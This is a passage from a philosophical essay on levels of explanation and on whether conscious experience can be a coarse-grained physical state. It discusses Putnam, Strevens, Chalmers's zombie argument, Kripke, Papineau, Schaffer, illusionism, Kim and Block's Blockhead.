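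Putnam accepted that physics explains why the peg is rigid, but he denied that an explanation of its rigidity must also explain everything that its rigidity explains. Elliott Sober objected in 1999 that the calculation about particles is also an explanation, though a long one, and that preferring the shorter one is a matter of taste. Sober is right that the calculation accounts for this peg's getting stuck. But whether an oak peg would have got stuck is a matter of fact, and someone who had only the calculation for a steel peg would need a new one to find out.

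### Which details make a difference?

The witness and the peg suggest four questions to ask about any coarse description:

1. Does it predict anything besides the regularity that it was meant to explain?
2. Does it hold across different realisers?
3. Does it tell us what would have happened if things had been different?
4. Does it leave out only details that make no difference to the effect?

The dormitive virtue fails mainly on the first question, because it predicts only that more people will fall asleep after taking opium. It could do well on the second, since many chemically different drugs make people sleepy. A description can therefore hold across realisers without being explanatory.

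Michael Strevens develops the idea behind the fourth question in his 2008 book *Depth*. He starts with a causal model detailed enough to guarantee the effect, then removes or loosens one detail after another. If the model still guarantees the effect without some detail, that detail made no difference. In the peg example, we can leave out the peg's material and loosen its exact width to "between 0.71 inches and an inch", but we can't leave out its corners. Strevens also requires the model to describe a single kind of causal process. "The peg is too wide, or somebody has nailed it to the table" guarantees that the peg won't go through the hole, but it joins two unrelated causes with an "or".

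In Robertson and Wilson's collection, Strevens asks why models that leave out so much are so often accurate. One of his examples is a simple model of x rabbits and y foxes:

- rate of change of rabbits = Rx − Pxy
- rate of change of foxes = Qxy − Sy

R is the rate at which rabbits breed, S is the rate at which foxes die, and P and Q depend on how often foxes catch rabbits. Both populations are steady when there are S/Q rabbits and R/P foxes. If R = 0.4, P = 0.01, S = 0.3 and Q = 0.001, that means 300 rabbits and 40 foxes. Suppose a poison kills both species at the same rate, lowering R to 0.3 and raising S to 0.4. The steady numbers become 400 rabbits and 30 foxes, so the poison leaves more rabbits in the long run. Few people would guess this, and nobody could read it off a list of where each animal was.

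Whether a particular fox catches a particular rabbit depends on where they are. Strevens argues that over many encounters such accidents roughly cancel out, as heads and tails do over many coin tosses. This needn't happen in every system. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, a change to one cell can alter everything that follows. A coarse account of a mental state will work only if small differences in the brain roughly cancel out in the way Strevens describes, and researchers have to find that out case by case.

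### Choosing the right variable

A coarser description can leave out irrelevant details without explaining anything new. Eleanor Knox, in the same volume, imagines an engineer who works out whether passengers will survive a car crash. The engineer can safely round everybody's mass to the nearest kilogram, but learns nothing new about crashes by doing so. Robertson and Wilson, in their *Introduction* (2024), call levels of this sort "cheap", because leaving out any details at all produces one.

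Knox thinks that a good change of variable does more, and illustrates this with springs. Two equal masses, m, slide along a line between two walls. A spring of stiffness k connects each mass to the nearer wall, and a spring of stiffness c connects the masses to each other. Let x₁ and x₂ be the distances that the masses have moved to the right of their resting places, and a₁ and a₂ their accelerations. Then:

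- m·a₁ = −k·x₁ − c·(x₁ − x₂)
- m·a₂ = −k·x₂ − c·(x₂ − x₁)

Each equation contains both positions, so we can't work out how either mass will move without considering the other. But if we subtract the second equation from the first, we get:

- m·(a₁ − a₂) = −(k + 2c)·(x₁ − x₂)

The difference x₁ − x₂ is how far the masses compress the middle spring, and its acceleration depends only on its own value. Whether the masses are 3 and 1 millimetres from their resting places or 7 and 5, the middle spring is 2 millimetres shorter than usual. If the difference is also changing at the same rate in both cases, it will be the same in both at every later moment.

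Someone who keeps both the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference still has all the information about the positions. The improvement therefore comes from finding the quantity that the compression depends on, and we can safely discard the other only after we have found it. Knox stresses that this dependence is a fact about the springs, not just about our description of them.

Knox doesn't count the springs as a new level, because a slight change in either position can change the difference. A better case is another circuit in the lobster's stomach, in which eleven neurons control three teeth and produce two main patterns. In one, all three teeth squeeze together, and in the other, the two side teeth move against the middle one to cut and grind. As with the pyloric rhythm, many changes in the individual neurons don't alter the pattern. To explain how the lobster copes with tough food, we need to know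 which pattern the neurons are producing, and a record of every neuron would contain that fact but not single it out. If "intends to dial 911" is a good explanation, that is because it picks out something similar in the witness.

### Silent rehearsal and the thumb-twiddling instinct

Psychology has examples of both explaining and renaming. In the 1970s Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch developed a theory of short-term memory in which people remember a list of words partly by rehearsing it, or repeating it silently to themselves. The theory would merely rename short-term memory if "rehearsal" meant only "whatever keeps words in memory". But silent speech takes time, so the theory predicts that people will remember more short words than long ones, and in 1975 Baddeley, Neil Thomson and Mary Buchanan found that they did. It also predicts that short words will lose this advantage if people have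 to say "the, the, the" aloud while they read the list, because they can't rehearse it, and the experimenters found this too.

Margaret Wilson and Karen Emmorey later tested the theory on a group its inventors had not had in mind, deaf people who used American Sign Language. They remembered short signs better than long ones, unless they had to keep their hands busy with another movement. Rehearsal therefore seems to work in much the same way with hands as with speech, and the theory can leave out which muscles a person would use. Speakers and signers both have human brains, so this may not be multiple realisation by Polger and Shapiro's strict conditions. Some psychologists now think that short words are easier to remember for other reasons, such as having more words that resemble them. The theory may therefore turn out to be wrong in a way that a mere label could not be.

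Early twentieth-century theories of instinct often did much worse. In 1931 Edwin Holt mocked them as "word magic". He said psychologists credit a man with a herd instinct if he goes about with others, an antisocial instinct if he walks alone, a thumb-twiddling instinct if he twiddles his thumbs, and an instinct for not twiddling them if he doesn't. Nobody can predict from the thumb-twiddling instinct when the man will start or stop, or what else he will do. The instinct does hold across realisers, because anyone who twiddles their thumbs has it, whatever their brain is like.

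An appeal to instinct can explain behaviour rather than just rename it. In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose uses its bill to roll a stray egg back to the nest. If someone takes the egg away after the goose has started, the goose often keeps pulling its bill towards the nest. An instinct of this kind has a definite trigger and a fixed course, so researchers can predict what the goose will do in situations its ancestors never met.

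### Sketches of mechanisms

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that explanations like Baddeley's are incomplete even when they succeed. Psychologists often explain an ability by breaking it down into simpler ones, a method called functional analysis. The philosopher Robert Cummins compared this to explaining how a factory makes a product by listing the jobs along its assembly line. Piccinini and Craver regard such an analysis as a sketch of a mechanism. It leaves out the parts of the brain that carry out the simpler abilities, and it becomes a full explanation only when researchers add them.

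They make a good point that psychologists may need to look inside the brain to find out which set of simple abilities people have, because two different sets could produce the same behaviour. If no part or process in the brain does anything like silent rehearsal, the theory of rehearsal is false, however well it predicts what people remember.

It is less clear that every coarse explanation has gaps. Adding the positions of the peg's particles would not improve the explanation of its behaviour. Daniel Weiskopf and other critics have argued that psychological models can also explain well without describing the brain's parts. Craver and David Kaplan later denied that mechanists think more detail is always better, and said that only relevant detail counts. That brings their view closer to Strevens's, although they and their critics can still disagree about which details are relevant.

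We can also add detail in two ways. Craver (2015), in *Levels*, distinguishes levels of mechanisms, which relate a whole to its working parts, from levels of abstraction and realisation. Dividing silent rehearsal into a temporary store and a process that refreshes it would take us down a level of mechanism. Adding the exact timing of every neural impulse to a description of the same rehearsal would only make the grain finer. A theory can be a sketch because it lacks information about parts, even if its grain is not too coarse.

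### Mistaking the model for the brain

Mazviita Chirimuuta's chapter in *Levels of Explanation* is about a different danger, that neuroscientists will mistake their simplifications for the brain itself. The neuroscientist David Marr recommended studying vision at three levels: what the visual system computes and why, which steps and symbols it uses, and what hardware carries out the steps. He introduced these levels with the example of a cash register, which adds prices. It could use Arabic or Roman numerals, and either method could run on many kinds of hardware.

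Chirimuuta thinks it is no accident that Marr chose a machine. Engineers design computers so that programmers can ignore the hardware, but nobody designed the brain. In a computer, the properties that hold the machine together are separate from the ones that process information, whereas in a living cell, signalling and staying alive may be too closely connected to separate. For example, scientists long thought that glial cells, which are very numerous in the brain, only kept neurons supplied, but these cells now appear to play a part in cognition as well.

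Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect neat levels in living things. A watchmaker who first builds stable sub-assemblies is much more likely to finish a watch than one who puts it together piece by piece, and Simon thought that evolution must also have built complex organisms from stable parts. William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich reply that evolution often reuses old parts for new functions. This tends to produce systems with connections running in all directions, which don't divide neatly into levels.

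Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists simplify, since people may have no other way to understand something as complicated as the brain. The mistake is to assume that because we can describe the brain in neat levels, it has them.

A defender of coarse descriptions can reply that leaving out details is different from adding something false. A description that gives only the mean energy of the four-particle gas, for example, is incomplete but true. A diagram in which each region of the brain does one job and hands the result to the next may be false of the brain. Chirimuuta's warning counts more against the diagram than against the mean. However, it also applies to anyone who assumes too quickly that the omitted details make no difference, as scientists did with glial cells. Researchers can test that assumption by changing the details and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

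### Beliefs without a personal level

Many philosophers would say that "the witness intends to dial 911" belongs to the personal level, the level of whole people and what they consciously think and want. They contrast this with a subpersonal level, which includes processes that people can't observe in themselves, such as the early stages of vision. Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, argues that there is no separate personal level. In his view, the best scientific models of intelligent behaviour freely mix personal and subpersonal states, and dividing them into levels adds nothing to the explanation. He points out that gases and solids also have different causal properties, but nobody thinks that nature has a gaseous level and a solid level.

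Suppose Pylyshyn's witness dials 9, then 1, and then hits the 2 beside it. This is an error because the witness intended to dial 1 again, so we can't explain it as an error by describing only muscles. But beliefs and intentions alone wouldn't explain why the witness hit 2. For that, we may also need the tremor in the witness's hand and the way the motor system corrects a movement already under way.

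If Rupert is right, people can still have beliefs. He thinks that beliefs, desires and conscious states may well appear in the best models, alongside everything else. To explain the emergency call, the witness's beliefs must make a difference, but they don't have to be on a level of their own. Rupert does reject the idea that philosophers can find out about a personal level just by reflecting, without looking at research on what causes behaviour. John McDowell, for example, thinks that the very idea of a belief involves an ideal network of rational connections. Rupert doubts that any state fitting that description causes what people do. He would rather revise the philosophical account of belief than conclude that nobody believes anything.

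### Explanation and identity

Even a coarse explanation that does well on all four questions does not show that the mind is physical. Descartes could have accepted Pylyshyn's explanation, because if the witness's beliefs and desires belonged to an immaterial soul that moved the body, we would still expect another 1, and for the same reasons. For Robertson and Wilson, an advantage of thinking in terms of levels of explanation is that it leaves metaphysical questions open. So physicalists need some other argument that the states psychologists describe are states of the brain.

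An identity can also be true without explaining anything. Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain. Historians can explain why Clemens took that name, but there is no further explanation of why he was the same man as Twain. Someone who noticed that Clemens and Twain were always in the same town would learn from the identity that there was no coincidence to explain, but not why Clemens went to any of those towns.

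If the pattern in Ann's brain is her belief that it is raining, then calling it a belief gives another name to something in her brain. This is no objection to physicalism, since physicalists expect one state to have both a psychological and a neural name. Showing that the word "belief" explained nothing would give psychologists a reason to stop using it, but would not show that beliefs are more than brain states.

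Some philosophers reply that we shouldn't accept an identity between mind and brain until we can see why it holds. Physicists can give a similar explanation for the temperature of a gas by showing that the motion of its molecules makes the gas expand and warms whatever touches it. Scientists could in principle explain Ann's belief about the rain this way, if its causal role defines it, but the way her headache feels is harder to explain.

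## Can conscious experience be a coarse-grained physical state?

A coarse description of Ann's brain might capture how her headache makes her wince and reach for the aspirin, but the headache also hurts. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), the physicist Sean Carroll extends the coarse-graining claim to how experiences feel. He thinks a person can be described completely in terms of quantum fields, or much more coarsely in terms that include experiences. A map, typically many-to-one, connects the two descriptions, so many different microscopic processes can correspond to "a person experiencing the redness of red".

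Carroll doesn't say what the map is. In *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, a post on his blog, he writes that the paper was not meant to explain how consciousness works. His main reason for believing in the map is the success of physics. Physicists have tested their theory of the particles in the brain at energies a billion times higher than those of the chemical reactions there. If experience were something extra, it would either alter how these particles move, in which case the theory is wrong, or make no difference to anything people say or do. Not every physicist dismisses the first option. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) gives "significant, if not overwhelmingly high, credence" to new laws associated with consciousness.

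Carroll prefers to say that brain states "correspond" to conscious states, not that they are conscious states, and he considers the difference slight. The difference is large for a physicalist, because property dualists also believe that experiences correspond to brain states. Carroll isn't a dualist, because he means that talk of brain states and talk of conscious states describe the same physical situation. But the existence of a mapping from brain states to conscious states doesn't show that he is right.

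A stricter definition of the map doesn't help either. According to Carroll and Parola's *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), a coarse theory emerges from a fine one if the map between them gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the states change over time. The current coarse state is then enough to predict the next. But if an extra law like Broad's attached feelings to brain states grouped in this way, the map from brain states to feelings would pass this test too, even though the feelings would be an addition to the brain. Carroll and Parola put coarse theories with ingredients absent from the fine one in a separate category, "augmented" emergence. Physicalists and dualists disagree about whether the redness of red is such an ingredient.

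Clark (2021), in *Consciousness, Emergence, and the Limits of Poetic Naturalism*, objects that Carroll describes how a vocabulary emerges when he was supposed to explain how a property does. A chemist could start from the bonds in the coating of Clark's non-stick frying pan and explain, step by step, why food slides off. Anyone can inspect both the coating and the sliding food. With pain, scientists can inspect the neurons but not the hurting, so they have no agreed end point to work towards. Carroll points out that talk of experiences is useful for prediction. If someone tells us that a woman was conscious of being watched, we have a better idea of what she will do next. That is good evidence that such talk is about something real, but it doesn't rule out dualism, because a dualist could make the same predictions.

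No law of physics mentions wheels, but *Quantum Physics in Neuroscience and Psychology* points out that the physical facts about a cart entail that it has them. By contrast, the paper argues, the facts of classical physics don't entail how an experience feels.

### Zombies

David Chalmers made this contrast into a test in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. A high-level fact is nothing over and above the microphysical facts if it follows from them, so that nobody can coherently conceive of a world with the same physics in which it is false. The four-particle gas passes this test, because it would be a contradiction for energies of 1, 2, 3 and 6 to have a mean of 4. Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, quotes another example from Chalmers, about a wombat with two children. If a world matches ours particle for particle throughout the lives of the wombat and its offspring, it makes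 no sense to say that the wombat doesn't have two children in that world. Chalmers says the same about facts concerning buildings, economies and the weather.

He thinks that experience fails the test. A zombie world starts in the same physical state as ours, follows the same physical laws and has the same outcome for every random quantum event, but nobody in it is conscious. Zombie Ann winces, complains and takes an aspirin, and nothing hurts. The argument against physicalism is short:

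1. A zombie world is conceivable.
2. If a zombie world is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If a zombie world is possible, the physical facts don't guarantee experience.
4. So physicalism is false.

Coarse-graining doesn't answer this argument. Let G be the group of all brain microstates that go with pain. Someone with a list of G and a complete physical description of Ann could work out whether her brain is in G, just as they could work out a mean. So Chalmers can accept that G is a physical macrostate and that Ann is in it. But it doesn't seem to follow that being in G hurts. A coarser description contains less physical information than the full one, so if the full description doesn't entail that being in G hurts, no coarser description will.

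Many physicalists reject the second step because people can seem to conceive of things that are impossible. A reader commenting on Mitchell Porter's *Does functionalism imply dualism?* (2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, mentioned the unsolved question of whether the mathematical classes P and NP are equal. Mathematicians can entertain either answer without noticing a contradiction, but one of the two is impossible.

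Carroll answers the zombie argument by reversing it. He argues that we can conceive of purely physical matter accounting for consciousness as we know it, so this must be possible. If consciousness can be physical in this way, a physical duplicate of a conscious person must be conscious too, so zombies are impossible. Carroll doesn't expect this to convert anyone, since people will find zombies conceivable only if they find physical consciousness inconceivable. A dualist could answer that physical consciousness is harder to conceive of in any detail than a zombie, because we would have to see how the matter amounts to an experience rather than just leave the experience out.

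Carroll also replies that a zombie Carroll would write the same paper, and a zombie Chalmers would insist that he was conscious. Another reader of Porter's post turned this into a game. Ann and a zombie copy of her, who can't tell that it is a zombie, each see a button. If neither presses it, they share $1,000. If both press, they get nothing, and if only the conscious one presses, they share $1 million. Ann may be certain that she is the conscious one, but if her certainty leads her to press the button, the copy's brain will go through the same steps and the copy will press it too. Carroll concludes that if zombies are possible, we can't rely on introspection to tell whether we are conscious, although introspection was the reason for doubting physicalism. Chalmers has replied that Ann's evidence is the experience itself, which her copy doesn't have. That answer is consistent, but it means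 that Ann's best evidence doesn't affect anything she says about it.

### Heat and the feeling of heat

In lectures from 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that the comparison between pain and heat fails. If heat is molecular motion, it could not have been anything else, because "heat" and "molecular motion" refer to one thing, and nothing could exist without itself. Yet it seems that heat might have turned out to be something else, such as the fluid many eighteenth-century chemists thought it was.

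Kripke has an explanation for this appearance. When we think we are imagining heat without molecular motion, we are really imagining a world where something other than molecular motion gives people the sensation of heat but isn't heat.

If pain is the firing of C-fibres, this identity could not have been otherwise either. But again it seems that it could, since we can apparently imagine C-fibres firing without pain, or pain without C-fibres firing. To explain this appearance in the same way, an identity theorist would have to say that we are imagining something that feels like pain but isn't. But anything that feels like pain is pain. So unless the identity theorist finds another explanation, either can occur without the other, and they are not identical.

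The argument works just as well if we replace the firing of C-fibres with being in G. It also suggests why the analogy with temperature is appealing. Before physicists identified heat with molecular motion, they set aside the feeling of warmth as an effect of heat on people. That left effects such as the expansion of gases and the melting of ice, which we can explain by molecular motion. We can't set the feeling aside in this way when it is what we want to explain.

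Pain may be a slightly awkward example for Kripke, since some patients on morphine report they still have their pain but no longer find it distressing. This suggests "pain" covers at least two things, a sensation and its unpleasantness. Kripke could still repeat his argument for each, because a state that feels unpleasant is unpleasant.

### Looking for green

Porter's post presents the problem informally, using colour. Shades of green plainly exist, Porter says, but arranging colourless particles in a pattern doesn't make them green. A materialist may answer that leaves aren't green in the relevant sense and that the green is in the experience of seeing them. But the experience is supposed to be in the brain, which is also made of colourless particles, so the green is still missing. Porter suspects that many materialists put the green in a "subjective space" without ever saying where that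 space is in the physical world, which makes them dualists without noticing it. Porter doesn't recommend dualism, and would prefer a physics with different basic entities.

Several readers objected that Porter had confused being green with being an experience of something green. One quoted the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who wrote in 1959 that trees and wallpaper can be green, but not the experience of seeing them. This is a good answer to the simplest version of the argument, because if experiences of green aren't green, a surgeon's failure to find anything green in the brain proves nothing. But what it is like to see a leaf still differs from what it is like to see a strawberry, and Porter can ask where that difference is in the physics.

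A physicalist might argue that researchers can hope to find brain states whose relations mirror the relations between colours. Porter thinks matching structures are too easy to find to settle the matter. For example, a machine that alternates between two states shares a structure with the Earth's movement towards and away from the sun. One commenter complained that Porter had only restated a problem that every theory of consciousness faces, including theories based on quantum physics. Porter replied that if a theory treats experience as basic, there is no need to locate it in anything else. That is true, but such a theory also leaves experience unexplained.

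Goff makes the argument more carefully in *Putting Consciousness First*. To explain the redness of an experience, a physical theory would first have to express it. Scientists can place red among the other colours by its hue, saturation and lightness, but a colour-blind neuroscientist could learn all of this without finding out what red looks like. Goff infers that physical theories can't express redness and so can't explain it. This inference requires that the neuroscientist lacks a fact, rather than only a way of thinking about a fact.

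### Smooth notes and busy neurons

Experience also seems too smooth to be a brain state. Lockwood, in *The Grain Problem*, credits this difficulty to Wilfrid Sellars. It is a different issue from Bechtel and Mundale's complaint about describing minds coarsely and brains finely. When Ann hears a note on a violin, it seems smooth and unbroken, but in her auditory cortex ions are crossing the membranes of many separate cells. If her experience is that activity, it is odd that the experience doesn't seem grainy.

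Lockwood thinks it makes no sense to say that Ann's experience is a coarse-grained view of her brain activity, as if she were seeing it from far enough away. A newspaper photograph consists of black dots on white paper, but it looks like smooth patches of grey from a normal distance because the reader is separate from the page and the reader's eyes lose some of the detail. Ann's mind isn't separate from her brain activity, so it can't view it from a distance. Giving her an inner picture of the activity doesn't help, because that picture would also be a pattern of neural activity.

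Lockwood considers the reply that temperature and liquidity are real features of matter, so what we are aware of might be large-scale features of the brain. He answers that liquids are liquid entirely because of what their molecules do, and that matter can appear to us in large-scale terms only if something represents it in those terms.

This answer seems too quick. The lamp next to the gas responds to the mean energy without first registering the four separate energies and blurring them. A fifth cell that switches on whenever at least two of the toy brain's four cells are on does so without first identifying which ones. If the parts of Ann's brain that produce her judgements about the note respond only to some average over many neurons, she will notice no gaps, and no inner observer has to overlook them. Nothing in her brain has to be smooth either. Dennett has long insisted that a brain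 can fail to represent gaps without representing that there are none.

So coarse-graining explains why Ann can't detect the detail. Lockwood thinks more is needed because he accepts Bertrand Russell's idea that in experience we meet a small part of the brain as it is in itself. If introspection shows Ann the true nature of her experience, and shows it to be smooth, then her experience can't be many separate events. A physicalist can avoid this conclusion by denying that introspection shows the true nature of experience. People who think experiences are made of tiny experiences in the brain's particles have more trouble, because a pain doesn't seem to be made of anything.

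The grain problem has two other parts. First, the spatial layout of the brain has no obvious counterpart in experience. This is not very worrying for a coarse-grained theory, because the relations between macrostates needn't resemble the spatial arrangement of the parts. Second, neurons in the visual and auditory cortex fire in much the same way, although a flash is nothing like a sound. Lockwood compares this to painting a Turner sunset with only black and white paint. A functionalist can say that the difference lies in what the neurons are connected to and what they do. Lockwood replies that this explains at best the structure of experience, not its quality, which brings back Chalmers's problem.

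Lockwood himself denies that the fine description is the basic one. In quantum mechanics, a physicist can ask many sets of questions about a system, and no set is more fundamental than the others. In quantum field theory, a field has no exact value at a point, only average values over regions. Lockwood suggests that consciousness corresponds to one preferred set of questions about part of the brain, so the smooth note is not a blurred version of something more real. He offers this only as a hint of a solution. It doesn't explain why one set of questions should be preferred for that part of the brain, or why the answers should be consciously experienced at all.

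### Two ways of thinking about one state

In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Papineau accepts that nobody could deduce how pain feels from the physical facts, but remains a physicalist. He thinks we can't deduce it because we have two kinds of concept for the same state. We think of salt as the white, crystalline stuff that dissolves in water, so a chemist can in principle show that sodium chloride fits the description. But we think of pain by having it, or by imagining it, which brings a faint copy of it to mind. Philosophers call concepts that work this way phenomenal concepts. They contain no description, so a physical theory can't show that some brain state fits one.

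Papineau uses this to answer Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When Mary first sees something red, she seems to learn something, and Jackson originally concluded that some facts are not physical. Papineau says she acquires a new way of thinking about a state she already knew about. If he is right, Goff's colour-blind neuroscientist also lacks a concept rather than a fact.

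On this view, scientists identify pain with a brain state because they find that pain occurs exactly when certain neurons fire, and that the two have the same causes and effects. For example, both start with a trapped nerve and stop with aspirin. This identity can't be deduced from physics, just as nobody can deduce from physics that Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain. Since Clemens and Twain were the same man, there is no coincidence to explain in their always being in the same place.

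Papineau also answers Kripke. He agrees that the concept of pain refers to pain directly, rather than through an effect that something else might have had. But a concept can refer directly without revealing everything essential to what it refers to. Someone can have a pain and think about it without knowing what it consists of. So we can conceive of Ann's brain state without her pain because we have two unconnected concepts, and our ability to do so doesn't show whether the state could occur without the pain.

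Most people, including Papineau by his own account, still find such identities hard to believe. One of his explanations is that thinking about pain usually involves something like pain, while thinking about neurons doesn't, so the neural description seems to leave the pain out. That is a mistake, since a description of a thing doesn't have to contain it. Papineau also notices that even physicalists say the brain "gives rise to" feelings. That phrase fits fire and smoke, which are cause and effect, but not sodium chloride and salt, which are the same thing.

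William S. Robinson argues in *Papineau's Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition* (2007) that, on this theory, the difference between seeing red and seeing green would have to be identical to a difference between two patterns of neural firing. A harp's shape and timbre belong to one harp, but nobody thinks they are one property, and Robinson finds it no more plausible that seeing red is a neural property. He acknowledges that dualists who think experiences move the body have to give up the completeness of physics, and that other dualists have to give up the belief that we pick a strawberry because of how red it looks. Robinson takes the second option. Papineau's view seems easier to accept, because people can be wrong about whether two things are distinct, and Papineau has some explanation of why they would be wrong here.

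A further problem for a coarse-grained theory is that we can't tell from phenomenal concepts which physical state they refer to, or at what grain. In Ann, an exact pattern of firing, a looser pattern and a causal role may all be present whenever she is in pain, so evidence for identifying pain with one of them also supports identifying it with the others. Papineau even doubts that being "like something" marks a real boundary in nature, apart from the boundary between states people can use in reasoning and states they can't. He therefore suspects that whether a fish's neural processes are conscious may be a bad question. Anyone who thinks that a fish either feels pain or doesn't will find this hard to accept.

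Hemmo and Shenker concede less than Papineau does. On their Flat Physicalism, a mental state is an aspect of the brain's microstate, and they deny that we can conceive of the two as not identical. If the identity holds, someone who claims to imagine the aspect without the pain is claiming to imagine the aspect without itself. This blocks the zombie argument at its first step. But while we can show a doubter the contradiction in the gas case by adding up the energies, in the pain case there is a contradiction only for someone who already accepts the identity, so the denial gives a dualist no reason to accept it.

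### Gaps between atoms and molecules

Schaffer has a different objection, that almost nothing passes Chalmers's test. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, suitably bonded, are supposed to guarantee a water molecule. But some philosophers hold that atoms never compose anything, so there are three atoms in a certain arrangement and no molecule in addition to them. This view may be wrong, but it isn't contradictory. A perfect film of every particle wouldn't settle whether it's true, because the film would look the same either way.

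Even if the atoms do compose something, it doesn't follow that its mass is the sum of theirs. Masses add up in Newton's physics but not in special relativity, so arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee the sum. Schaffer concludes that we can conceive of a "dead world" with all our particles but no organisms, only particles arranged in the shapes of wombats and people, yet few philosophers would infer from this that life is non-physical.

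Schaffer thinks that principles of grounding close these gaps. They connect more fundamental facts with less fundamental ones, much as laws of nature connect causes with effects. He imagines a creature with three C-fibres, each firing at an intensity from 0 to 5. Under a grounding principle, the strength of its pain is the sum of the three intensities, so intensities of 1, 1 and 5 give a pain of 7 out of a possible 15. This theory of pain is coarse-grained because 27 of the 216 possible combinations add up to 7. Schaffer agrees that zombies are conceivable and that no rule of logic excludes them, but he thinks they are metaphysically impossible because they would violate the grounding principles.

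Schaffer is right that Chalmers's favourite examples rely on assumptions about wholes and parts, but it is less clear that the gaps are alike. In the dead world, wombat-shaped things still feed and produce smaller ones, and all that is missing is an extra item on a philosopher's list of what exists, whereas in the zombie world nothing feels pain. Schaffer allows that we are much less likely to overlook the absence of experience, and suggests that this is because we know our own experiences so intimately.

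The imaginary creature also illustrates a weakness in the solution. Arithmetic guarantees that 1, 1 and 5 add up to 7, but not that a total of 7 feels moderately painful. A dualist could accept the same equation as a law linking brains with feelings. Schaffer says the total grounds the pain, whereas the dualist says it produces the pain as something further. But since Schaffer defines metaphysical impossibility as what the grounding principles exclude, he can't use the impossibility of having the total without the pain as independent evidence that the equation is a grounding principle rather than an extra law.

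### Denying the feel

Illusionists agree with Chalmers that physical facts could never entail phenomenal properties as philosophers usually describe them, and conclude that nothing has such properties. Keith Frankish popularised the name in 2016, and Dennett is the best-known defender of the view. Illusionists don't say that Ann is pretending or that her headache is imaginary. According to the blog post *Manifest and fundamental consciousness*, they reject the theory that consciousness really is irreducible and out of reach of any outside observer, but not consciousness as it appears to us.

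If they are right, a coarse-grained theory of the mind has less to explain. It must explain Ann's wincing, her reports, and her conviction that her headache has a feel that no scientist could describe. That conviction is a belief, and physicalists can treat it like her belief that it is raining.

It is hard to say what the illusion consists of. A straight stick only looks bent in water, but seeing it look bent is itself a conscious experience. If the hurting of Ann's headache is an illusion, it still seems to her that she hurts, and by Kripke's reasoning, seeming to hurt is hurting. An illusionist can reply that "seems" means only that Ann's brain represents her as having a special inner feel and leads her to judge that she does. This reply is coherent, but people who accept it must doubt what they are often surest of.

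Goff sees no stable position between Dennett and Chalmers. On his view, either a theory must explain our own experience, in which case physical theories fail, or it needn't, in which case there was never a special problem. Papineau's view looks like a counterexample. He thinks Ann's headache is real and hurts, and denies only that she can tell by introspection that the hurting isn't physical. Goff would have to show that nobody can know they are in pain without also knowing what pain is.

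### Reducing thought but not feeling

In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim divides mental properties into those that reduce to physics and those that don't. He argues that a property reduces if we can define it by its causal role, find what fills that role in a given kind of creature, and explain how it does so. Biologists reduced genes in this way. They defined a gene as whatever passes on inherited characteristics, found that DNA does this, and explained how. After that, it makes no sense to ask why DNA comes with genes.

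Kim thinks that beliefs, desires and intentions will reduce in the same way, even though nobody has a complete definition of any of them. If having a belief is just having something that does a certain job, then nothing about the belief is left to explain once we know what does that job. Such states are the most favorable case for a coarse-grained theory of the mind.

How experiences feel may not be definable by causal role. Suppose that ripe tomatoes look to Bob the way lettuce looks to Ann, and the other way round. Bob has learned to call tomatoes "red", and he stops at the same traffic lights as Ann. If two people with the same functional organisation could differ like this, no causal role captures how red looks. Philosophers also explore whether this is possible by imagining neurons replaced with chips. Kim does save part of experience for physicalism. Ann and Bob can both tell red from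 green, and both find orange closer to red than to blue. These similarities and differences affect what people do, so a functional definition can include them, but it leaves out the quality itself.

Kim's own exclusion argument implies that a nonphysical quality can't cause anything physical. He considered this a small loss, as his title indicates. It may seem larger in the case of pain, because on his view, if Ann's headache had felt like a mild tickle but had played the same causal role, she would still have complained of the pain and taken the aspirin.

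## How fine must the description be to capture a mind?

Even if Ann's headache is a coarse-grained state of her brain, we still have to say which one. Her brain's current microstate belongs to countless groups of microstates. One group contains every state that would make her reach for an aspirin, and another contains only states with almost exactly the same arrangement of molecules. The choice of grain determines what else could have a headache. If the grain is too coarse, we attribute minds to things that have none, a mistake Block calls liberalism in *Troubles with Functionalism*. If it is too fine, we make the mistake he calls chauvinism and deny minds to things that have them. Block argues that every version of functionalism makes one of these mistakes.

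### Two drinks machines

Block describes a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels and dimes. It has two inner states. In state 1, a dime produces a Coke, while a nickel moves the machine to state 2 without producing anything. In state 2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to state 1. State 2 in effect records that the customer has already paid five cents.

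Imagine a second machine that has a printed list of every possible sequence of coins up to some length, with the right output beside each. The first ten coins require 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries. Until the list ran out, no customer could tell the machines apart. A description that records only which coins go in and what comes out therefore groups them together, while a finer description that also records the inner states and what each leads to separates them.

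Philosophers have imagined a person who works like the second machine. In the version in Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, surgeons remove someone's brain and connect the body by radio to a computer running a vast set of spreadsheets. Each sheet lists the possible states of the sense organs, the right response of the muscles to each, and the number of the sheet to open next. The entries make the body do exactly what it would have done with its own brain. Philosophers call the result Blockhead, after Block, who invented the first cases of this kind. Building a Blockhead would take more resources than the universe contains, but a theory of what minds are should still settle whether it would have a mind. Most functionalists say it wouldn't, so for them a description of behaviour alone is too coarse to capture a mind.

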